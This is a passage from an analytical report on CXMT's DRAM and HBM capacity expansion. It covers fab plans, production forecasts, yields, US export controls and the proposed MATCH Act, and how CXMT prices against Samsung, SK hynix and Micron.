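The listing also pays for fewer new wafers than its size suggests. CXMT originally planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan, about 70% of it for upgrading production lines and DRAM technology and the rest for research. Yicai Global's *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities* reports that in September the company assigned 18 billion yuan of the surplus to a research base and a wafer-testing plant. The plant should prevent a bottleneck as production grows, but it doesn't make any memory.

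Outside investors cover much of the cost of CXMT's fabs. CXMT owns less than a third of each of two companies that run its fabs, although agreements with other shareholders give it more than 70% of the votes in each. Investors in the Beijing fab include companies linked to the local development zone.

### Which fabs exist, and which are only plans?

TrendForce's *CXMT Reportedly Eyes Second Beijing 12-inch DRAM Fab* (2026) summarises Reuters reports on CXMT's fabs. Nikkei Asia's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch* gives dates for Shanghai. Wang and colleagues provide the Shanghai capacity below.

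| CXMT fab | Status | Wafers per month | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hefei, first and second fabs | running | about 200,000 together | – |
| Beijing, first fab | running | about 100,000 | – |
| Shanghai, two phases | under construction | possibly over 400,000 when full | tools from the second half of 2026, production from 2027 |
| Hefei, new fab | under construction | not disclosed | no firm date |
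| Beijing, second fab | planned, in early talks | not disclosed | no date |
| Further fabs, for a total of ten or more | rumoured | unknown | mostly within two years, according to the rumour |

The existing fabs have little idle equipment. CXMT's managers told shareholders in October that the Hefei and Beijing fabs were running at high utilisation with full order books, 华尔街见闻 reports. CXMT can still add capacity at these sites by installing more tools, and Wang and colleagues expect the fabs to finish ramping up in 2027.

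CXMT's Shanghai site matters most for the longer term. Nikkei Asia's sources expect it to have two or three times the capacity of the Hefei base. Hefei's capacity is about 200,000 wafers a month, so Shanghai's would be 400,000 to 600,000, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate. The site will make DRAM for servers, PCs and cars, and CXMT is also expanding its HBM lines there.

The second Beijing fab is much less certain. Reuters reported that CXMT was seeking at least 60 million yuan ($8.9 million) from the development zone. That is less than a thousandth of the cost of a modern fab, so either the contribution is a token one or the figure is wrong.

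### The report of ten new fabs

The highest count of planned fabs comes from a short EconoTimes article of November 14, 2026, *China's Planned Fab Expansion May Weigh on DRAM Contract Prices*. It reports that Charles Kau (高启全), a former president of the Taiwanese DRAM maker Nanya, said CXMT plans ten fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere. Most of the capacity would become available within two years.

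EconoTimes gives a second-hand account of Kau's statement without saying where or when Kau made it, and no earlier report has been found in Chinese or English. CXMT has announced no such plan. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030* mentions "10 or more big DRAM fabs" in passing but gives no source for the number.

Ten could be the total number of fabs CXMT eventually wants, rather than ten more. Tom's Hardware counts the second Beijing fab as its sixth, or its seventh if Shanghai's two phases count separately, so reaching ten would take three or four more. Ten additional fabs, at 100,000 wafers a month each, would add a million wafers a month, which is more than Samsung's entire DRAM capacity. Nobody could fill that many fabs in two years, since SemiAnalysis expects all four leading makers together to add 665,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 2028.

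### How quickly will the new fabs fill?

Forecasts of CXMT's capacity agree closely for 2026 and then diverge. Like SemiAnalysis, the investment research firm Citrini expects 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month* (Li, 2026) gives the same number. Some of these reports may rely on each other, but a mid-year capacity of about 300,000 fits between that forecast and SemiAnalysis's estimate of 265,000 for the end of 2025.

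| Forecast for CXMT | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 350,000 | 420,000 | 500,000 | – |
| Citrini | 350,000 | – | – | 950,000 in 2030 |
| Reuters | – | – | – | over 600,000, no date |

The Reuters figure is the capacity CXMT would have once its current projects are fully operational, while SemiAnalysis forecasts how many tools will be in place by a given date, so the two are compatible. If CXMT kept adding capacity for 80,000 wafers a month each year after 2028, it would pass 600,000 wafers a month in early 2030. The Reuters figure may even be low, because the three running fabs and a full Shanghai site would together provide about 700,000.

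Citrini's forecast for 2030 is much harder to reach. Starting from SemiAnalysis's estimate of 500,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, CXMT would have to add capacity for another 225,000 a month in both 2029 and 2030. That is almost three times its pace in 2026 and about twice what SemiAnalysis expects Micron, the fastest-growing maker, to add in 2028. Citrini also assumes that Chinese toolmakers can supply enough lithography machines after 2028, which Tom's Hardware considers too optimistic.

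The other Tom's Hardware article attributes the 30% market share in its headline to an investor, Dan Niles, who thinks China as a whole could reach that share by 2030. It isn't a published CXMT target either.

### Why the share of bits grows slowly

CXMT's share of DRAM revenue rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10% a year later, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网. The research firm Omdia put it at 7.67% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026). Much of the increase came from higher prices. CXMT earns almost all its revenue from conventional DRAM, whose price rose much more than that of HBM. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT's average price rose by about 57%, while its bit shipments rose by 11%.

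SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's share of the world's DRAM output, measured in bits, to rise from 9% in 2025 to 12% in 2027. It expects CXMT's wafer capacity to grow by 58% over those two years, but because rivals are also expanding, CXMT's share of world capacity would rise only from about 13% to 17%. Yole Group expects CXMT's capacity share to rise from 11.1% to 13.9%.

SemiAnalysis estimates that a CXMT wafer will deliver about a third fewer bits than the average wafer from other makers in 2027, the same gap as in 2025. CXMT is moving more of its production to its newest node, G4, but its rivals are upgrading too. CXMT's lower yields also reduce its output.

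A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so CXMT's 2027 output will come from wafers it starts between October 2026 and September 2027. If its capacity grows steadily, it will start an average of about 367,000 wafers a month in that period, 13% fewer than the year-end figure of 420,000. Other makers have the same delay, but CXMT is growing faster, so the delay affects its share.

CXMT will also use more wafers for HBM. The next table shows CXMT's wafer total minus SemiAnalysis's estimates of those HBM wafers, alongside the earlier estimate of how many conventional wafers the three large makers can process.

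| End of year | CXMT, all DRAM | CXMT, HBM | CXMT, conventional | Three large makers, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 260,000 | 1,308,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 320,000 | 1,326,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 365,000 | 1,330,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | – |

More than half of the wafers that CXMT adds in 2028 go to HBM. Wang and colleagues think this makes little commercial sense at current prices, since conventional DRAM earns CXMT more and provides over three times as many bits per wafer. They expect it anyway because the Chinese government wants a domestic supply of HBM for AI chips. If CXMT followed its commercial interest, it would produce considerably more conventional DRAM than the table shows.

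A gain of three percentage points also requires a large increase in output. If the world's bit supply grows by 15% a year in 2026 and 2027, CXMT would have to ship 76% more bits to raise its share from 9% to 12%. It would then provide about a fifth of the growth in world supply.

### CXMT's additions beside those of its rivals

CXMT will add more wafer capacity in 2026 than any other DRAM maker, according to SemiAnalysis.

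| Wafers per month added | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT | 85,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 | 235,000 |
| Samsung | 15,000 | 50,000 | 110,000 | 175,000 |
| SK hynix | 60,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 210,000 |
| Micron | 30,000 | 90,000 | 115,000 | 235,000 |
| CXMT's share of these additions | 45% | 26% | 20% | 27% |

CXMT loses its lead in added capacity in 2027, when Micron adds more. By 2028, CXMT adds less than any of the other three makers, because the fabs they began building after the last bust are filling up. Over the three years, CXMT and Micron add the same number of wafers, but Micron's wafers hold more bits.

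CXMT matters more to buyers of conventional DRAM than these totals suggest. By the end of 2027, it would add 105,000 conventional wafers a month to its 2025 capacity, while the three large makers together would add only 22,000. That would give CXMT more than four fifths of the four companies' growth in conventional wafers. The exact share is uncertain because the comparison combines estimates from SemiAnalysis and TrendForce.

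The large makers can still add more conventional memory than CXMT by upgrading their existing fabs. Raising the bits per wafer by 10% across their 1.33 million conventional wafers a month would be equivalent to adding 133,000 wafers a month, more than CXMT's entire increase.

DIGITIMES reports a broader estimate that Chinese memory capacity could grow by up to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026. Analysts expected little effect on global supply before 2027 because new capacity usually takes nine to twelve months to ramp up.

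### Can CXMT build a cleanroom in 12 months?

Several reports say CXMT builds unusually fast. TechPowerUp writes that it builds a cleanroom in 12 months, compared with two years for other makers. TweakTown's *CXMT is considering a second Beijing DRAM fab* repeats the figure but doesn't give start and completion dates for any fab. Without those dates, readers can't tell whether the 12 months begin with the foundations or when workers start fitting out a finished building.

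The claim is plausible for the cleanroom. Local governments help CXMT with money and sites, and in Hefei they have gathered suppliers around it, including a gas plant on the site and two packaging companies next to the fab. But CXMT allows much more time for other buildings, with 30 months for the new research base and 37 months for the test plant. These periods may include installing equipment, and the projects may be less urgent than a fab, so they don't disprove the claim, but they suggest that CXMT has no general method for completing a chip plant in a year.

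If CXMT builds a cleanroom in 12 months and then needs the same eight to ten months as SK hynix to install tools and make its first production wafers, it will take 20 to 22 months in total. SK hynix's Y1 fab will need almost three years. An unnamed CXMT employee told Tencent Technology, in an article republished by 华尔街见闻, that fabs the large makers began this year would need almost two years to reach mass production. That is close to the total calculated for CXMT, but the employee was describing the industry's large makers, so it isn't evidence that CXMT builds faster.

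Going from the start of construction to full output takes about two and a half years, including a ramp of nine to twelve months. Even if construction of a second Beijing fab began in January 2027, the fab would not produce its first wafers until the autumn of 2028 or reach full output until the second half of 2029. A larger fab would take longer to fill.

Fast construction might therefore save CXMT about a year on each new fab, which is an advantage during a shortage, but other limits remain. Tom's Hardware points out that CXMT would need thousands of experienced engineers to go from three fabs to six, as well as tools that export controls make harder to buy. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to add fewer wafers in 2027 than in 2026, and sees little chance that it could speed up enough to disrupt the market.

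### YMTC's move into DRAM

YMTC is at a much earlier stage. It began in 2016, building on XMC, an existing Wuhan chipmaker, and has so far used its own fabs for flash. Tom's Hardware's *China's premiere memory-maker YMTC plans two additional Wuhan fabs* cites Reuters for most of what is known about its plans. The table also includes Citrini's estimates for two smaller DRAM companies, JHICC and Swaysure.

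| Project | Status | Full capacity (wafers per month) | Amount for DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC, Wuhan phases 1 and 2 | running | 200,000 together | none reported |
| YMTC, Wuhan phase 3 | under construction, tools arriving | 100,000 | about half |
| YMTC, two further Wuhan fabs | planned | 100,000 each | some, not yet decided |
| JHICC, Jinjiang | first tools due by the end of 2026 | 120,000, first phase 60,000 | all |
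| Swaysure, Shenzhen | building complete | 140,000 | all |

Reuters expected YMTC's phase 3 to start operating in late 2026, while Nikkei Asia gave 2027 as the target for production. Phase 3 should reach 50,000 wafers a month during 2027. If half of those are for DRAM from the start, YMTC will have about 25,000 DRAM wafers a month, or 1% of the world's capacity. At full capacity, the same split would provide 50,000 DRAM wafers a month.

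Even the first 25,000 may take longer, because customers still have to approve YMTC's DRAM. Nikkei Asia's sources said that YMTC had finished developing its own DRAM products after more than two years of work. Wccftech's *China's YMTC Fires Back at US Chip Restrictions with Three New Fabs*, which also draws on Reuters, reports that YMTC has sent customers LPDDR samples, expects their feedback by the end of the year, and will use it to decide how much DRAM to make. Flash is also in short supply, so YMTC could profitably use the space for flash if its DRAM disappoints.

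Citrini projects that YMTC and XMC will make about 50,000 DRAM wafers a month in the near term and 200,000 by 2030. Reaching 50,000 would require phase 3 to run at full capacity, which is unlikely before 2028. Reaching 200,000 would take two thirds of the combined capacity of the three new Wuhan fabs, unless XMC makes some of the wafers elsewhere.

JHICC and Swaysure could in theory add more than YMTC, because they already have large buildings. Citrini believes the Chinese government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with them and with XMC. That would let them put empty cleanrooms to use much sooner, although each company would still have to buy tools and learn to run the process. If every project succeeds, Citrini expects China's own makers to reach about 600,000 DRAM wafers a month once these first fabs are running, and 1.41 million by 2030. CXMT would account for two thirds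 of the 2030 total.

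## Can Chinese makers produce the memory AI hardware needs?

CXMT already makes conventional DRAM that works in servers, but at a higher cost per bit than the three large makers. Its HBM is much further behind. In October 2026 CXMT was preparing limited production of HBM3E with only 20–30% of the output usable, while its rivals were mass-producing the newer HBM4. YMTC is still waiting for customers to approve its first DRAM.

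### DDR5 and LPDDR5X

CXMT makes most of its DRAM on a node called G4, which Wang and colleagues consider equivalent to the large makers' 1z node. Chip sizes support this, since CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 chip is smaller than SK hynix's chip on the older 1y node and larger than its chip on the newer 1a node. The large makers have since moved to 1b and 1c, so G4 is three generations behind their newest node.

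CXMT's older node is a bigger disadvantage for cost than for speed. In November 2025 the company announced DDR5 running at up to 8 gigabits per second per data line and LPDDR5X at up to 10.7. The DDR5 module described earlier, with a bandwidth of 51 gigabytes per second, runs at 6.4. Makers test finished chips and sell the slower ones in lower grades, so buyers can't tell from a top speed how many chips reach it.

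CXMT doesn't publish its yields. Wang and colleagues suspect that G4's yield is still below the 85–90% normal for a mature node, because CXMT's profit margins were low in 2024 and 2025. Low margins are weak evidence of low yields, since large chips, low prices and the cost of new fabs also reduce margins.

Their cost estimate is more informative. They put CXMT's cost of making a bit of DDR5 in early 2026 at over 30% more than that of the three large makers. Chip size alone could explain almost all of a 30% gap. A wafer holds about 970 of CXMT's chips or 1,250 of SK hynix's 1a chips, so with equal wafer costs and yields, CXMT would pay 29% more per bit. If wafer costs were equal but CXMT's yield were 80% and SK hynix's 90%, the gap would be 45%. So either CXMT's yield is close to its rivals', its wafers are cheaper to process, or the true gap is well above 30%.

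A gap of this size matters little at current prices. Wang and colleagues put CXMT's gross margin at over 70% in the first quarter of 2026. If a batch of DDR5 costs a large maker $100 to produce and CXMT $130, CXMT earns a 70% margin at a price of about $433, and the large maker earns 77%. CXMT would cover its production costs until the price fell by more than 70%, and at that point the large maker would still have a 23% margin. CXMT's higher costs would therefore hurt it in a severe glut, but they are no reason for it to hold back output during a shortage.

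CXMT's next node, G5, should be equivalent to 1a. If G5 chips are as small as SK hynix's 1a chips, each wafer will hold 29% more chips than at G4. A fab with an 85% yield at G4 would need a yield of at least 66% at G5 to make as many working chips per wafer. Wang and colleagues expect G5 to be harder to design and manufacture, and warn that low early yields could slow the growth of CXMT's bit supply.

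### Getting into servers

CXMT used to depend heavily on phones, but its server revenue has overtaken its mobile revenue for the first time, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026). *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* (Li, 2026) reports that the company is still pushing further into server memory. Alibaba Cloud, one of its main customers, owns almost 4% of CXMT and so has a financial interest in its success.

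Server buyers are harder to satisfy than phone makers. An RDIMM has extra DRAM chips for error correction and a chip that relays commands to the DRAM. Buyers typically test these modules with each CPU model they plan to use, because a module that works with one memory controller may cause errors with another. They also run the modules hot and under heavy load for long periods and count the errors. Before placing large orders, they try the modules in a limited number of servers.

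Buyers test modules this carefully because one bad module can crash a whole server. If each module has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, a server with 32 of them has about a 3% chance of at least one failure. Moving to a new node changes the chip, so buyers would probably repeat much of the testing when CXMT switches to G5.

TrendForce's finding shows that CXMT has passed these tests with some customers, but not that it can supply every kind of conventional DRAM in AI systems. The LPDDR5X modules in a Vera Rubin rack, for example, would need separate approval from NVIDIA.

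### HBM3 and HBM3E

In June 2026, CXMT was still struggling to produce 8-high HBM3 reliably. Wang and colleagues modelled an overall yield of about 25%, based on yields of 35% on the wafer and 70% in stacking, so most of the losses occur at the wafer stage. Stacking should improve faster, because packaging tools face fewer export controls and CXMT has experienced partners such as Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese packaging company.

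Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, which customers were likely to want by 2027. Later reports suggest it did. In August, Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026) described small-scale production of HBM3E and plans to expand it in 2027. Several Chinese AI chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were testing the memory and hoped to use it in products as early as 2027. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls the small-scale production "risk production", a trial run before the maker has finished proving the product.

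Two unnamed people told Reuters that 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E output met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK hynix (*China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, October 28, 2026). One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. CXMT did not comment.

If these are yields for finished stacks, CXMT is doing about as well with HBM3E as Wang and colleagues expected it to do with HBM3, which is easier to make. If they cover only the wafer stage, a stacking yield of 70% would reduce the total to 14–21%. Even if they are for finished stacks, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK hynix for each one it can sell. This is consistent with one source's statement to Reuters that CXMT's HBM3E would cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT has sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve the yield.

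In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. The next table compares the standard versions with the HBM4 in NVIDIA's Rubin GPU. CXMT has not published its own specifications.

| One stack | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3, 8-high | 16 | 0.8 |
| HBM3E, 8-high | 24 | up to 1.2 |
| HBM3E, 12-high | 36 | up to 1.2 |
| HBM4 in Rubin | 36 | 2.4 |

A 12-high HBM3E stack would match the capacity of a Rubin stack but deliver only half the bandwidth, or about a third if it ran at HBM3 speeds. An accelerator with eight stacks at HBM3 speeds would need at least 21 milliseconds per token with the 140-gigabyte model used earlier, compared with about 7 on Rubin. It could still run the model, but users would wait longer for answers, and the operator would need more accelerators to do the same work.

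Chinese accelerators are designed around slower memory. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap lists the Ascend 950DT, planned for the end of 2026, with 144 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, which is half the capacity and about a fifth of the bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin. The roadmap describes the memory as Huawei's own HBM design. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to develop custom HBM that departs from the industry standard. This could narrow the gap in bandwidth, but it wouldn't solve the problem of yield.

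Many Chinese chip designers still prefer foreign HBM. Since December 2024, US rules have barred Samsung, SK hynix and Micron from selling HBM2E, an older generation, or anything more advanced to China. Some companies stockpiled memory before the ban. Others get it through offices or partners in third countries, or buy partly assembled systems, remove the HBM and mount it on Chinese processors. Reuters' sources said HBM from unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50% as memory costs made it harder to increase output.

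CXMT's HBM could therefore find buyers in China despite its disadvantages in cost and performance, but a company that can buy HBM4 has almost no reason to choose it.

### Which chipmaking tools China can buy

Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV lithography machines. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of one to China under heavy US pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese companies bought DUV machines instead, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. More than 300 DUV machines are now running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+.

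US controls on other tools depend partly on what a fab makes, so a fab that makes older chips can buy equipment that an advanced fab cannot. The controls cover equipment for DRAM at 18-nanometre-class nodes and finer, according to Tom's Hardware, and G4 is finer than that. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists advanced tools for deposition (adding thin layers of material), etching, measuring, testing and moving wafers. US lawmakers worry that CXMT and others buy tools for older fabs and later move them to advanced lines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

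YMTC has been on the US Entity List since 2022, so suppliers need a licence to sell it US technology. This could slow its move into DRAM even if customers like its samples.

### Why more DUV steps raise the cost of a bit

DUV machines use light of a much longer wavelength than EUV machines, so they cannot print the most closely spaced lines of an advanced DRAM chip in one exposure. Engineers can divide the pattern between two or more exposures. They can also print lines that are further apart, deposit material along their edges and etch away the rest, leaving two lines for each one printed. Both methods add processing steps, and misalignment between steps can ruin chips.

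The extra exposures also use up lithography capacity. If a new node needs 50 DUV exposures per wafer instead of 40, the same machines process 20% fewer wafers. CXMT would have to buy more machines to maintain its wafer output, and it competes for them with other Chinese chipmakers and with ASML's customers elsewhere.

A new node can therefore fit more bits on a wafer without making them cheaper. Suppose it provides 30% more chips per wafer, but the extra steps raise the cost of a wafer by 15% and the yield falls from 85% to 75%. The cost of each bit relative to the old node is:

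1.15 ÷ (1.30 × 75 ÷ 85) ≈ 1.00

The maker gets 15% more memory from each wafer, but its cost per bit stays the same. These numbers are illustrative, and the yield should improve with experience. Meanwhile, rivals with EUV may be cutting their costs with each new node, in which case CXMT's disadvantage would grow.

The lack of EUV probably explains little of CXMT's current cost gap. Micron used only DUV until its 1-gamma node, so CXMT could in principle reach the equivalent of 1b, two generations beyond G4, without EUV. CXMT's limited experience with yields and limited access to other tools are more immediate problems.

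### Servicing, spare parts and Chinese replacements

Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so engineers from ASML and from Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, work full-time inside customers' fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. US rules prevent American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing advanced Chinese fabs. The Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service those fabs, even when the machines are ones they could no longer sell to the same customer.

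Experts disagree about what would happen if that stopped. ChinaTalk cites some who think all of these machines would be unusable within a year. It expects a less extreme outcome itself, because many of the service engineers are Chinese employees or contractors who could keep doing the work for someone else. According to IO+, critics of the bill also warn that Chinese chipmakers could take the machines apart and copy them.

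Spare parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A DUV machine, for example, occasionally needs a new laser, normally from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. China's RSLaser might be able to supply a substitute, and unauthorised vendors already sell copied parts.

Chinese companies can replace some types of whole machines better than others. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced chips require, but they may process fewer wafers an hour, and their makers could not quickly replace all the foreign tools. Li reports that CXMT is speeding up its tests of Chinese-made equipment. DUV-only production needs extra etching and deposition, so Chinese toolmakers can help with part of the additional work.

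Lithography is the main gap. SMEE and SiCarrier are developing DUV machines in China, but according to Tom's Hardware, they are unlikely to make large numbers of the type needed for advanced chips any time soon. If the ASML machines in Chinese fabs stopped working, China would have no obvious replacement.

### The MATCH Act and the rules in December 2026

The US government made no major change to its controls on chipmaking tools between December 2024 and mid-2026, according to ChinaTalk. Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act on April 2, 2026, to tighten the controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

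The original bill names five Chinese companies, including CXMT and YMTC, and covers all their fabs and affiliates, which would close the loophole for tools bought for older fabs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, officials would normally have to refuse licences for new tools, spare parts, servicing and technical support. The Commerce Department currently has more freedom to decide each case.

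The bill would also press allies to adopt the same rules. If they refused, the United States would claim authority over foreign machines that contain US technology. According to press reports, allies would have 150 days to comply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text from April, allows 240 days and a possible 60-day extension. It would apply to foreign products with even a tiny amount of controlled US content, and it would expire after five years.

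Congress has not passed the MATCH Act. Its supporters have been trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of the year (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). On December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the proposal too broad and thought it might have to wait until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to oppose it, and the European Commission had objected to the United States imposing controls on its allies.

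The Dutch have a lot to lose, since China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. JPMorgan estimates that the bill would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, 葉 reports. ASML could also face penalties in China, which has adopted decrees against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

Even if the bill became law at the end of December 2026, allies would have until the end of May 2027 under the 150-day version, or until late August under the 240-day version, which an extension could push to late October. CXMT could use that time to stockpile machines and parts for its Shanghai fab, where it planned to start installing tools in the second half of 2026. The revised House text mentions the risk of stockpiling.

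A ban on new tools would mainly limit CXMT's growth after 2027. A ban on servicing and parts could also reduce output from fabs already running. CXMT makes roughly a tenth of the world's DRAM bits, so losing 10% of its production would remove about 1% of world supply, close to the entire shortage TrendForce estimates for 2026.

### Conventional DRAM or HBM?

CXMT's share-listing prospectus does not mention HBM. But Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028 because of the government pressure described earlier. Their forecast of 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 now looks high, because Reuters reported only limited HBM3E production for the last months of the year.

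CXMT's share of finished HBM would be much smaller than its share of wafers. If its overall yield stayed at 25% while its rivals averaged 65%, its 12% of the wafers would produce only about 5% of the usable chips.

The choice greatly affects how much memory CXMT can supply. The table shows how much it could make from the 55,000 wafers a month that Wang and colleagues expect it to assign to HBM at the end of 2027. It assumes 970 DDR5 chips per wafer with an 80% yield, or about 520 HBM3 chips of typical size. Each chip holds 2 gigabytes. The world total of 4.2 billion gigabytes a month comes from third-quarter revenue and Counterpoint's average price.

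| Use of 55,000 wafers a month | Output (million GB a month) | Share of current world DRAM supply |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM | 85 | 2.0% |
| HBM3 with a 25% overall yield | 14 | 0.3% |
| HBM3 with a 50% overall yield | 29 | 0.7% |

If Chinese makers produced HBM at current yields instead of conventional DRAM, the world would have about 71 million gigabytes less DRAM a month, or 1.7% of today's supply, even counting the HBM. China would get enough HBM for about 97,000 accelerators a month with 144 gigabytes each. That may be worthwhile for a government that wants its own AI industry, but it would leave less memory for servers, PCs and phones.

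Making HBM instead of conventional DRAM would hurt CXMT's profits. On these assumptions, a wafer of conventional DRAM provides six times as much memory as a wafer of HBM. If conventional DRAM sells for about $15 per gigabyte, HBM would have to sell for about $90 per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and for more than that to cover the cost of stacking. TrendForce expects HBM3E to cost $18–20 per gigabyte outside China in 2027. Chinese buyers who already pay several times the normal price might come close to paying $90, but few could afford large volumes at that price.

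If the overall yield rose to 50%, the price needed would fall to about $45 per gigabyte, which desperate Chinese buyers might well pay. CXMT would then have a commercial reason to make more HBM, and doing so could slow the growth of its conventional DRAM supply.

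## Who can buy Chinese DRAM, and is it cheaper?

Chinese DRAM is no longer much cheaper than other DRAM. By the summer of 2026, CXMT was charging close to what Samsung and SK hynix charge for similar chips and selling nearly all of its output to Chinese customers. Private companies outside China may buy from it, but from December 2027 US law will stop federal agencies from buying products that contain its chips.

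### What CXMT charges

CXMT's average price per bit in the first quarter of 2026 was 5–10% below that of the three large makers, according to Wang and colleagues. They expected the gap to widen during the year because the large makers sell more server DRAM, which costs more per bit than memory for phones and PCs. A maker that sells less server DRAM can therefore have a lower average price even if it charges the same as its rivals for the same chip.

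Later reports compare similar products. In August, Nikkei's sources said CXMT's DRAM for PCs cost as much as Samsung's, according to TrendForce. CXMT's phone memory usually differs in price from SK hynix's by a single-digit percentage or a negligible amount, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*. A merchant in Shenzhen's electronics market told Yicai that some CXMT products cost more than Samsung's. These sources are all anonymous, but they come from different parts of the market and broadly agree that CXMT's DRAM is little or no cheaper.

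CXMT used to compete on price. In 2023 its gross margin was −113%, so its chips cost more than twice as much to make as they sold for. The discount then seems to have shrunk quickly. CXMT's average price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in the three quarters to March 2026, a 4.3-fold rise overall, while contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 3.1- to 3.4-fold. Some of the difference probably comes from CXMT's shift to newer, more expensive products.

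In the third quarter of 2026, CXMT's revenue was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), 613% more than a year earlier, and its gross margin was 89.5%, 박 reports. At that margin, CXMT was selling memory for about nine and a half times what it cost to make. If its prices rose in line with the market in the second and third quarters, they were nearly five times as high as a year earlier, which would mean its shipments had grown by 40–50%.

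With a margin this high, CXMT can't have been selling near cost, but it could have been giving a modest discount, because charging 10% more would have raised its margin by only one percentage point. Comparing its share of revenue with its share of bits is more informative. CXMT earned 9.2% of the industry revenue that TrendForce reported for the quarter. It doesn't publish its share of bits, but Wang and colleagues' estimates of 9% for 2025 and 12% for 2027 suggest 10–12%. On those figures, its average price was 9–26% below that of other makers. The mix of products may explain much of this gap, but CXMT could still be discounting some of them.

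### When a discount would pay

CXMT's fabs are full, so it could not sell more chips by cutting prices. A 10% cut in the third quarter would have cost it 11.9 billion yuan (about $1.8 billion).

With idle capacity, a discount could pay for itself. To keep the same gross profit after a price cut, a maker needs:

extra sales ≈ price cut ÷ (gross margin − price cut)

At CXMT's third-quarter margin, a 10% price cut pays off if it raises unit sales by more than 13%. At its 2025 margin of 37.8%, unit sales would have had to rise by 36%. High margins therefore make price cuts more tempting once a maker has chips it can't sell. This assumes that rivals don't respond. If Samsung matched the cut, CXMT would win few new customers and both companies would earn less.

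CXMT could reach that point if phone and PC sales fell further or if its Shanghai fab filled faster than orders grew. The Shenzhen merchant thought CXMT would struggle to keep its prices up if the large makers returned to consumer memory. CXMT might also accept a lower price from a cloud company for a large server order.

CXMT doesn't expect to lose its pricing power soon. In November, its managers forecast a stable gross margin for the fourth quarter (郑, 2026, *直击长鑫业绩说明会*). But profit grew only 3% from the second quarter to the third, while revenue grew 19%, so the fastest part of the boom may be over. CXMT has also begun mass production on its G5 node (张, 2026, *长鑫科技业绩会回应新工艺、长期供货协议、业绩预期等问题*), which should give it more room to cut prices in a downturn once yields improve.

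### Chinese customers come first

CXMT earned only 3% of its 2025 revenue from sales outside mainland China and Hong Kong, Yicai reports. If those sales were also 3% of the bits it shipped, and CXMT made about 10% of the world's DRAM, it would have sold about 0.3% of world supply directly to foreign buyers. More of its memory than that reaches other countries, because Chinese companies export phones and PCs that contain it, and Hong Kong distributors may resell chips abroad.

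Phone memory was CXMT's largest business in 2025, when LPDDR accounted for 66% of its revenue. Its customers include Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, according to SemiWiki. One of Yicai's sources estimated in July that CXMT's memory was in more than 30% of Android phones sold in China, excluding Huawei's, and others expected the share to approach 50% soon. Huawei is also a customer, and Nikkei's sources said it was among the Chinese companies for which CXMT was reserving much of its capacity.

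Cloud companies are becoming more important customers for CXMT as it moves into servers. Its prospectus names Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance as major customers, along with the PC maker Lenovo. Many of these sales go through distributors, according to The Next Web's *China’s CXMT wins a reported $3bn memory deal with Tencent* (2026), so CXMT's accounts may not show which companies use its chips.

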